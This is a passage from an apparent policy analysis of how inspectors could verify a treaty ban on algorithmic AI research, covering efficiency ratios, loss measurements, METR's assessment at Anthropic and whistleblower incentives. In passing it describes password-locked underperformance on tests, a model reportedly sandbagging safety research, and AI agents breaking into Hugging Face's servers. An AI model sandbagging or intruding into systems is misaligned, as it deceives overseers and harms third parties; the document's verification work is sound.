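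If the curve and the declaration are each typically off by a factor of two, and their errors are independent, a law-abiding laboratory would show a ratio of 3 or more about 13 percent of the time. (This treats a factor of two as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.) To wrongly flag only 1 percent of honest models, inspectors would have to ignore every ratio below about 10. A tenfold gain represents two years of progress at the historical rate, or 24 years at the 1.1-fold annual rate the ban aims for.

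Inspectors can detect much smaller efficiency gains if they reduce the errors. Replaying parts of the training run would make the declared figure more reliable, and training several reference models at each size would improve the curve. If both errors fell to about 20 percent, inspectors could flag a ratio of 1.8 with the same 1 percent rate of false alarms. The capability test is therefore much more useful alongside an audit than in place of one.

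Building the curve from five reference models, spaced between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, would take about a million hours on H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed, or six weeks on 1,000 chips. A larger problem is that measuring a ratio of 3 for a model at the legal limit requires a reference model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which nobody may train once the agreement is in force. The verification body would have to train such models beforehand, obtain an exemption, or extend the curve past its last point and hope that the trend continues.

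### How quickly methods have improved

The ratio means little without an estimate of how fast efficiency normally rises. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate. It fits a formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. The computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

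More recent estimates are higher and even less certain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the computation needed to train a model to an existing level of capability falls. Its headline figure is 60-fold a year, which halves the requirement every two months. Using the median trend instead gives 16-fold. Its forecast for the coming year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

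This "catch-up" progress is easier than reaching a new level at the frontier, partly because developers can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match. Newer models may also have been trained more on the kinds of questions in the tests, and may do more computation before they answer. For these reasons, the 60-fold figure probably overstates how fast training algorithms improve.

But catch-up progress is the kind inspectors would see. Models from before the ban would have used far more than 10^24 FLOP, so almost any illegal gain would first appear as a small new model matching a large old one. If the true rate before the ban was close to 20-fold a year, a ratio of 3 represents less than five months of work. A laboratory might then show such a ratio simply because its methods were a few months newer than the reference methods when the agreement began. The reference methods should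 therefore include everything laboratories were lawfully using at that point, which is another reason to require laboratories to deposit a dated record of their methods.

### Gains that appear only in large models

All these estimates assume that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found it false for the most important innovation.

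They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which they put at a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the innovations responsible. They trained small models with and without key innovations from the period, which together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from the literature that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. The total was under 100-fold, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

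To find it, they compared designs across a range of sizes. Before the transformer, developers often used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's as computation increased, so its advantage kept growing. Many of the other innovations showed little of this effect. By extending the growing gap to larger models and adding estimates from the literature, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. A factor of about three remains unexplained, and the largest part of the estimate assumes that a trend from small experiments holds for much larger models. Still, the experiments are good evidence that efficiency depends on scale. The researchers conclude that small models have improved far more slowly than people had assumed, and that measures of efficiency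 depend strongly on the chosen reference.

The effect on an inspector's ratio can be large. Suppose error falls with computation C as C^(−a) under the reference methods and as C^(−b) under the new one, with b larger than a. The computation that the reference methods need to match the new one then grows as C^(b/a), so the ratio grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is 25 percent larger than a, the ratio rises tenfold between 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP. A method with a ratio of 3 at the legal limit would then have a ratio of 0.3 in a test with 10,000 times less computation, and would look like a mistake in that test.

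An inspector who found such a method in the code and tried it on a small model could wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Inspectors would also be misled if they measured a laboratory's ratio on a model of 10^22 FLOP and assumed that it held for the laboratory's largest run. They have to report the size at which they measured a ratio, because even the 7.2-fold estimate for the transformer can be right at only one size. They also have to report the reference methods they used.

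The finding is fairly encouraging for the ban as a whole. If all the innovations that work equally well at small scale together gave less than a 100-fold gain in 11 years, they gave less than 1.52-fold a year. A hidden group with a few chips would probably find mostly these modest gains. It could still train several small models and compare the slopes, as Gundlach and colleagues did, to look for a method whose advantage grows with scale. But only a large training run could confirm that the trend continued.

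### Other ways to get a high ratio

Even a precise ratio doesn't show what caused it. The most obvious alternative to a new algorithm is undeclared computation, which inspectors can look for in the chip-hour accounts. Several other causes would leave no discrepancy in those accounts.

**Better data.** A developer who buys a well-edited collection of textbooks may get a better model from the same number of operations. Article VIII would restrict a new method for selecting data, but not necessarily the purchase of better data. The score would be the same in both cases, so inspectors would have to examine the data and the program that filtered it.

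**Copying a stronger model.** In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another. The smaller model benefits from computation that someone else did, possibly years earlier, and that doesn't appear in its own declaration. This would be a serious problem under the draft agreement, which lets companies keep serving the powerful models they already have. A laboratory could distil one of them using well-known methods and show a very high ratio without discovering anything.

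Something like this may already complicate comparisons between Anthropic's own models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) drew separate trend lines through the scores of the company's Opus models and its larger Mythos models. The Opus scores were rising by about 35 points a year, and the Mythos scores by 27 to 29. One explanation dprkay offers is that Anthropic can now distil from Mythos into Opus, though two of the newest models score too close to the Mythos line for this to explain everything. The post is an informal analysis of published data points, and dprkay had no inside information about how the models were trained.

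Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time often increase together, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models of this kind appeared. Epoch AI also notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, computation at answer time and the use of written reasoning within the same few months, so nobody can separate their effects using the scores alone.

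Inspectors can remove some of the advantage of long answers by limiting what the model may do during the test. One of four measures that Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. These limits may explain the steady trend, but Epoch AI also notes that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this sort of task. A strict test may therefore also miss real improvements in training.

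**Training aimed at the test.** Developers can train a model on questions like those in a test, or the test questions can leak into the training data. The score then rises without a comparable gain in general ability. Secret questions help, but laboratories learn something about the test each time they take part, so the verification body would need a fresh supply. It would also have to test the old reference models on each new version to keep the curve valid.

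A laboratory that knows about the test can also hide an efficiency gain by making its model do worse. It could train the model to fail certain questions unless the prompt contains a password, or submit a weaker version. The model might also underperform without being told to, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research. Inspectors could reduce the risk by taking the model's parameters from a checkpoint whose hash appears in the training record, and by briefly training a copy on similar questions to see whether its score jumps. Even with these checks, they could treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate a laboratory but not a low one as proof that it had complied.

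### Measuring the model before reinforcement learning

Some of these explanations drop out if inspectors test the model at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. At that stage they can measure how well it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability p that it gave to the fourth. The tester repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, then averages:

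loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens. This loss is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity itself is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent. At 0.76, the figure is 47 percent.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed prediction loss as a shared measure of progress. He argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor of text, so developers should track how well their models predict. He published losses for 13 OpenAI models, measured on internal OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about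 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Cotra and Denain measured the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An inspector who saw such a bend under a ban would want an explanation. But as Raschka points out, OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, not training computation. Without the computation figures, an inspector could not calculate an efficiency gain.

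Loss has a clear advantage for inspectors because, as Pachocki notes, written reasoning does not lower it, so a model can't improve its result by thinking for longer. Its drawback is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with models that had nearly the same loss but very different scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of Kaplan's reply.

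| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

The 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 correspond to a 35-fold difference in computation on the invented scale of ten points for each tenfold increase. An inspector who compared o1 with a curve built from models like GPT-4o would report a very large gain in efficiency, while one who looked only at loss would report none. The computation used for reinforcement learning would account for some of the apparent gain.

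Loss and capability both measure something real, so a verification body should use a reference curve for each. If a model's loss is normal for its declared computation but its capability is far higher than expected, inspectors should examine its reinforcement learning, the computation it uses to answer, and its exposure to test questions. If its loss is also too low, they should examine its pretraining methods, its data and possible undeclared computation. This comparison narrows the search considerably, though distillation can affect either pretraining or later training.

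*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models were improving faster than before during much of that time. If a treaty had relied on loss alone, its verifiers could have seen almost no progress in the years when reasoning models arrived.

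Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this for models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch index rose about 52 percent as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. If it also held for the leading companies' private models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially since companies under such a limit would put more effort into the later stages of training.

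Kaplan makes the same objection more strongly. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that a ceiling on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, and that developers can change the measured loss by altering the training mixture or the evaluation format. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also want a limit on pretraining methods, which would require a measure of efficiency that loss alone does not provide.

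Comparing laboratories is also harder than comparing one laboratory's models over time. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, according to oaoage. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, which changes its average loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions concerns that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company had little unseen text to test on.

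A treaty could solve most of this by having inspectors measure every model on the same secret text and divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still need to choose the text carefully, because a violator would want its model to look worse, and training on less computer code would make it do worse on a test made of code. oaoage reports that Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Manipulating several measures at once is harder, but only those tied to declared computation would help detect a banned method.

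### What METR could establish inside Anthropic

Outsiders have tried something close to this kind of inference with a company's cooperation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR asked how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the change was due to AI doing the research. METR was not trying to catch anyone, so a treaty inspector should expect at least roughly as much difficulty.

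According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

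METR's access was unusually broad. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage in which METR also lists measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

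METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR's overall judgment is that scores have risen "around twice" as fast, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

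METR's range is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and METR got it from a willing host, with nobody hiding results. Its tests were also running out of difficult questions, which makes further improvement harder to see.

Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at the public models could conclude that the pace had not changed apart from a single step up with Mythos. The unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. Treaty inspectors would also need to test models that a laboratory had not released, including old versions it had no plans to sell.

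To attribute the faster progress to better methods, METR had to address the main rival explanation, that Anthropic had increased its training computation faster than before. METR had the company's data on computation and says it is confident that this was not the cause. If computation kept growing at its earlier pace while capability grew about twice as fast, something else must have contributed. Readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot compare the full internal record with the scores.

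dprkay notices that METR's wording could leave room for a one-time jump. METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of training computation. A single unusually large model can raise the scores without changing the long-run growth rate, and dprkay found that a jump at Mythos fits the published points well if the subsequent trend is also 1.63 times as steep as before. The slope was 1.69 times as steep in a version that allowed ten weeks for the new model to affect research. Neither fit removes the acceleration, but both make it smaller. The efficiency ratio partly avoids this confusion, because it compares each model with its own declared computation instead of comparing two growth rates.

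*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a speed-up in capability growth implies a larger speed-up in the growth of efficiency. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by efficiency, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency was growing at rate m and computation grows at a constant rate c, doubling the growth rate of effective compute requires efficiency to grow at 2(m + c) − c, or 2m + c. That is three times the old rate if m and c were equal, and 2.5 times if c was half of m. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times on what she calls reasonable assumptions, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

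METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of its reasons are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which an inspector would need to check a research ban.

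Anthropic's concern is reasonable, and a treaty would not remove it, because a detailed account of how a laboratory became more efficient would help anyone who wanted to do the same in secret. A treaty inspector could publish only the ratio and keep the explanation confidential, but rival governments, like METR's readers, would then have only an estimate with a wide range and the assurance of people who had seen more of the evidence.

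Even people with access can draw different conclusions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

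Inspectors under a ban would have an easier comparison in one respect, because new models at 10^24 FLOP should score about the same every year if laboratories used only approved techniques and lawful data. An error in the reference curve that multiplies every ratio by the same amount cancels out when inspectors compare one year with the next. If they tested 16 models in each of two years, and the declarations were independently wrong by a factor of two, an alarm threshold of a 1.8-fold rise in the average ratio would keep false alarms at about 1 percent.

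At the historical rate, inspectors would see such a rise within a year. At 1.1-fold a year, it would take about six years. The comparison would show only that efficiency was rising somewhere among the declared laboratories, not which of them was responsible. Growing familiarity with the test could produce the same trend. The sample would also exclude models from a covert project, since inspectors can test only models they have been told about.

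## Whistleblowers, interviews and the reasons people report

A covert project can hide its models, chips and logs from inspectors, but its staff still know about the project. One of them could tell inspectors where the chips are, who gives the orders and what the experiments are for. Chip monitoring can't reveal an experiment's purpose, because a forbidden experiment and a permitted one may draw the same power. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. An agreement could also use whistleblowers from its first day, while much of the chip monitoring still needs years of engineering.

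People outside the research team may also notice something suspicious. For a hidden data centre, Baker and colleagues list the officials who ordered it, the construction, maintenance and security staff, the suppliers of chips and energy, and the people who handle contracts and payments. An electrician could notice that a warehouse has far more cooling than it needs without understanding AI. But a few researchers who test an optimiser on 16 chips need no builders and hardly any suppliers, so there may be nobody outside the team to notice.

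Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. This more cautious view fits algorithmic research better. Baker and colleagues were writing about projects with thousands of chips and typically hundreds of staff, and even for those projects they worry that a violator could use a small, well-vetted group.

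### One insider's choice

Suppose an engineer works in a secret state laboratory that develops better optimisers. She believes the work is dangerous and knows it breaks the agreement. If she reports it, she may receive a reward and will have followed her conscience. She may also go to prison, never work in her field again, and bring trouble on her parents and brother.

As a rough model, she has reason to report if

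qR + M > dL

where R is the reward, q is the chance that inspectors confirm her report and pay her, M is what following her conscience is worth to her, d is the chance that her employer identifies her, and L is what she loses if that happens. Suppose she would lose $10 million in future earnings, and leave conscience out for the moment. If her employer is certain to identify her and inspectors have an even chance of confirming the report, the reward has to exceed $20 million. If a secure channel cuts the chance of identification to 10 percent, $2 million is enough. Protecting her identity is therefore worth a great deal of reward money. The sum also has an obvious limit, because no reward makes up for a brother in prison.

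Some people will risk a lot of money for reasons of conscience. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Both men warned about the general direction of lawful work, whereas an inspector needs someone to reveal a particular secret. A state can also staff a secret project with people who believe in it.

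Governments can try to strengthen people's motive to report. Scher suggests that leaders publicly call banned research a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it, and encourage staff to report it. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, and the replies filled almost 700 pages. A leader who is running a secret project would make the same announcement without meaning it. Even so, an engineer ordered to do banned research could cite the announcement when she refused.

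### Rewards for reporting on a state

Scher models rewards on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If someone gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects. Informants can stay anonymous, and the law forbids employers to retaliate. The SEC has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, including about $600 million in 2023.

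The SEC can reward whistleblowers with a share of the fine because it can make a company pay. Nobody can easily collect a fine from a government that is hiding a laboratory, and the penalties it might fear, such as sanctions or an attack on its data centres, produce no money to share. The size of a fine would also be a poor guide to the value of a report, because three people who find a much better way to train models may not have earned any money from it by the time someone reports it.

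The parties could instead pay fixed rewards from a fund they fill in advance. The US State Department already offers set sums, often up to $10 million, for information about hackers who work for foreign governments. The reward should shrink as a project gets older, because inspectors of a research ban want to hear about an idea while people are still testing it. An informant paid a percentage may gain by waiting for the offence to grow.

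A reward is little use to an informant who is imprisoned for the research she reports. The draft agreement prohibits criminal action in retaliation, but a prosecutor could argue that a trial for banned research is not retaliation. An explicit promise of immunity would remove this doubt. American competition law offers a useful model. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape prosecution, so every member has to worry that another will confess first. But inspectors would probably want more than one witness from a research team, so later informants would also need some benefit, such as a lighter sentence.

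The agreement would also have the parties offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. This protects relatives who can reach the border, but police could still stop a whistleblower's family at the airport once the government suspected a leak. Inspectors may therefore have to wait until the family has left before acting on the report, and the project could finish more experiments in the meantime.

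She also needs a way to reach the inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that ordinary tools for private communication, including the anonymity network Tor, do not protect someone whose computer is compromised or who is being filmed. They propose that employees visit an office secured by the inspectors. The laboratory would have to send all its relevant staff at regular intervals, and every visit would last the same time. If 200 employees each spend half an hour there, the laboratory can't tell from the schedule who reported something. This can work for a declared laboratory, but a covert project would never send anyone. Its staff would have to make their reports at an embassy, during a trip abroad or from an unmonitored computer.

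One clause in the draft agreement could undo much of this protection. The verification body must keep an informant's identity secret except when disclosure is strictly necessary, but it may withhold nothing from the United States or China. If the engineer's laboratory belongs to either government, her report would go to the people she is reporting on. Even with her name removed, the details could identify her if only five people knew them. The agreement would need an exception for reports about those two governments, and each government would have to accept that the body might know something about it that the government itself did not.

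### How many people can keep a secret?

If each of N insiders has the same independent chance p of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

The term (1 − p) is the chance that one person stays silent for a year, and a secret survives only if every insider stays silent every year. The results below use an invented p of 1 percent.

| Insiders | Chance of a report within three months | Chance within two years |
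|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 12% | 63% |
| 287, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4 | 51% | 99.7% |

A project as large as GPT-4 would therefore be very hard to keep secret for two years, but a group of five probably would not be. For inspectors to have a 90 percent chance of exposing the group within two years, each member would need to have about a 21 percent chance of reporting each year. Better methods also shorten an illegal training run, so even 50 insiders may have only a few months to report it.

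The model is valid only if insiders decide independently, which is unlikely when one manager selected them all and one security service watches them. Suppose that half of all secret projects are so loyal or so closely guarded that nobody ever reports, and that p is 2 percent in the rest. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance that 50 people produce a report within two years falls from 63 to 43 percent, and adding people can't raise it above 50 percent. A government that thinks its rival might be running one of the silent projects has little reason to be reassured by the size of the rival's workforce.

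The value of p also varies. People may be most likely to report when they first learn what the project is for, or after they quarrel with a manager or leave. If a project has 50 posts and a fifth of its staff leave each year, about 70 people will have learned the secret after two years, and the 20 who left might be the most likely to talk. A manager can lower p by choosing staff carefully, and finding five people who are certain to stay silent is much easier than finding 50.

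In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p from three secrets that eventually came out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. For the NSA he counted 30,000 people over about six years, which gave a p of about 0.0004 percent a year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave about 0.025 percent. Using the lowest figure, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure.

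At Grimes's rates, 50 insiders would have between a 0.04 and a 2.4 percent chance of producing a report in two years. But the rates come from only three cases, with biases in opposite directions. The sample includes only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look too likely. It also counts all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders, though most probably knew little about the surveillance, which makes real insiders look less likely to leak than they are. Grimes also corrected a mathematical error in the original paper that allowed the chance that a secret had already leaked to fall over time when the number of conspirators shrank.

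Nobody offered Grimes's potential informants $20 million and a new home abroad. Rewards and protection might raise p well above these rates, but nobody has shown that they can raise it to 1 percent among the staff of a secret state project. The 1 percent figure is better treated as a target for the incentives than as a forecast.

The number of insiders may also fall as AI systems take over research. If a project replaced 45 of its 50 staff, the same p would give a 10 percent chance of a report within two years instead of 63 percent. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including leaders and those who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest that agreements could require AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could train this behaviour out of a model, but the people who did the training would know and could report it themselves.

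### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a test case for whether a state can keep a very large secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the ban took effect in 1975. Over the same years, Soviet leaders built up a huge programme to develop and produce these weapons. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products and employed about 30,000 people. The military also had its own laboratories.

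If 1 percent of the 30,000 insiders had reported each year, there would have been about 300 reports in the first year. Émigrés brought fragments of information, and a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspicious. But no senior scientist from the programme reached the West until October 1989, more than 14 years after the ban took effect. That month Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He revealed that Biopreparat was a cover for weapons work, that the programme was about ten times as large as Western intelligence had believed, and that it was developing plague that antibiotics could not cure.

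Many of the 30,000 did not know what they were working on. Managers told staff only what they needed to know, and the medical work gave everyone else a believable explanation. But even if only 1,000 people understood the purpose, one defection in 14 years is a rate of about 0.007 percent per person per year, about 140 times lower than the invented figure. Secrecy was also easier to enforce than it would be in many countries today. Soviet scientists with secret knowledge could rarely travel, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting.

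Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in late 1992. He described factories that could make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime, and said the programme had produced smallpox for use as a weapon. He gave far more detail than Pasechnik could have. But the Soviet Union no longer existed and President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted the programme was real, so Alibek's account came too late to expose the violation. Other governments did learn from it how large the violation had been.

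Alibek had believed that the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he visited former weapons sites in the United States with a Soviet delegation, and what he saw convinced him that the Americans had stopped. The engineer in the secret AI laboratory might also stay silent if she thought her country was only keeping up with a rival. Opening declared laboratories to foreign visitors could therefore both prove that those laboratories comply and remove a visitor's justification for staying silent about a secret project at home.

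Pasechnik's evidence did not end the programme by itself. British and American leaders privately raised his claims with Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts first visited suspected sites in January 1991, 15 months after the defection. Their hosts had cleaned up the laboratories and denied everything, but the visitors left with strong suspicions. A team doing banned AI research on a few chips could remove the evidence in much less than 15 months.

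### What the law protects in 2026

Whistleblower laws ordinarily protect people who report lawbreaking, so they would do little today for someone who reported algorithmic research, which is legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, because the risks that worried them weren't illegal. A ban would help by making the research illegal.

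**The United States** has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Members of Congress have proposed one, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the proposals. AI legislation in general has moved slowly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Employees can take evidence of securities fraud to the SEC, but developing an unusually efficient optimiser does not count as securities fraud.

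**California**'s SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some staff at companies developing the largest models when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The biggest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so it would leave out an engineer who works on optimisers. The company must also have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is 100 times the limit in the draft agreement. A new covert group would be far below that threshold. California's general whistleblower law has no compute threshold, but it protects only reports of lawbreaking.

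**The European Union** has had a general directive on whistleblowers since 2019, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report breaches inside their organisation or to the authorities. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. This goes further than the California law. But the AI Act does not ban research into more efficient training, so there would still be no breach to report.

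Even a strong law can fail if nobody can prove why an employer dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The draft agreement would forbid retaliation and cancel any contract term that stopped someone from reporting a violation. It would also protect contractors, suppliers and relatives, whom employment law often leaves out. A court would still have to decide whether a particular dismissal was retaliation.

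### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who talk to an outside evaluator are in an uncertain position, as a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows. On 1 October the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers, whom the press named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

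The researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR when METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that what OpenAI was telling staff and the public about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

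Outsiders cannot tell from the published facts which account is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three shared or with whom. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to keep such information from outsiders, but it could also be what an evaluator needs to understand an incident.

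The law may not help the researchers even if their account is correct. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, as saying that California protects reports to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, but has no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

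An international verification body could fall into the same gap, because it is neither the employee's own government nor part of the company. Parties to a research ban would have to name the body in their whistleblower laws and specify what an employee may reveal to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that laboratories and inspectors agree on those limits in advance, so that staff may describe a violation but may not hand over models, data or code. Someone in Korbak's position would then not have to guess what the employer will tolerate.

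Dismissals can deter people who were never involved from reporting. If a well-known case halved each insider's yearly chance of reporting from 1 to 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one of 50 insiders would report within two years would fall from 63 to 39 percent.

### Asking people who have not come forward

Most insiders will probably never volunteer information, so inspectors would have to approach them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. The work would be manageable if they started with the 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading companies. Interviewing each of them twice a year for two hours would take 20,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time interviewers,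 not counting preparation and travel.

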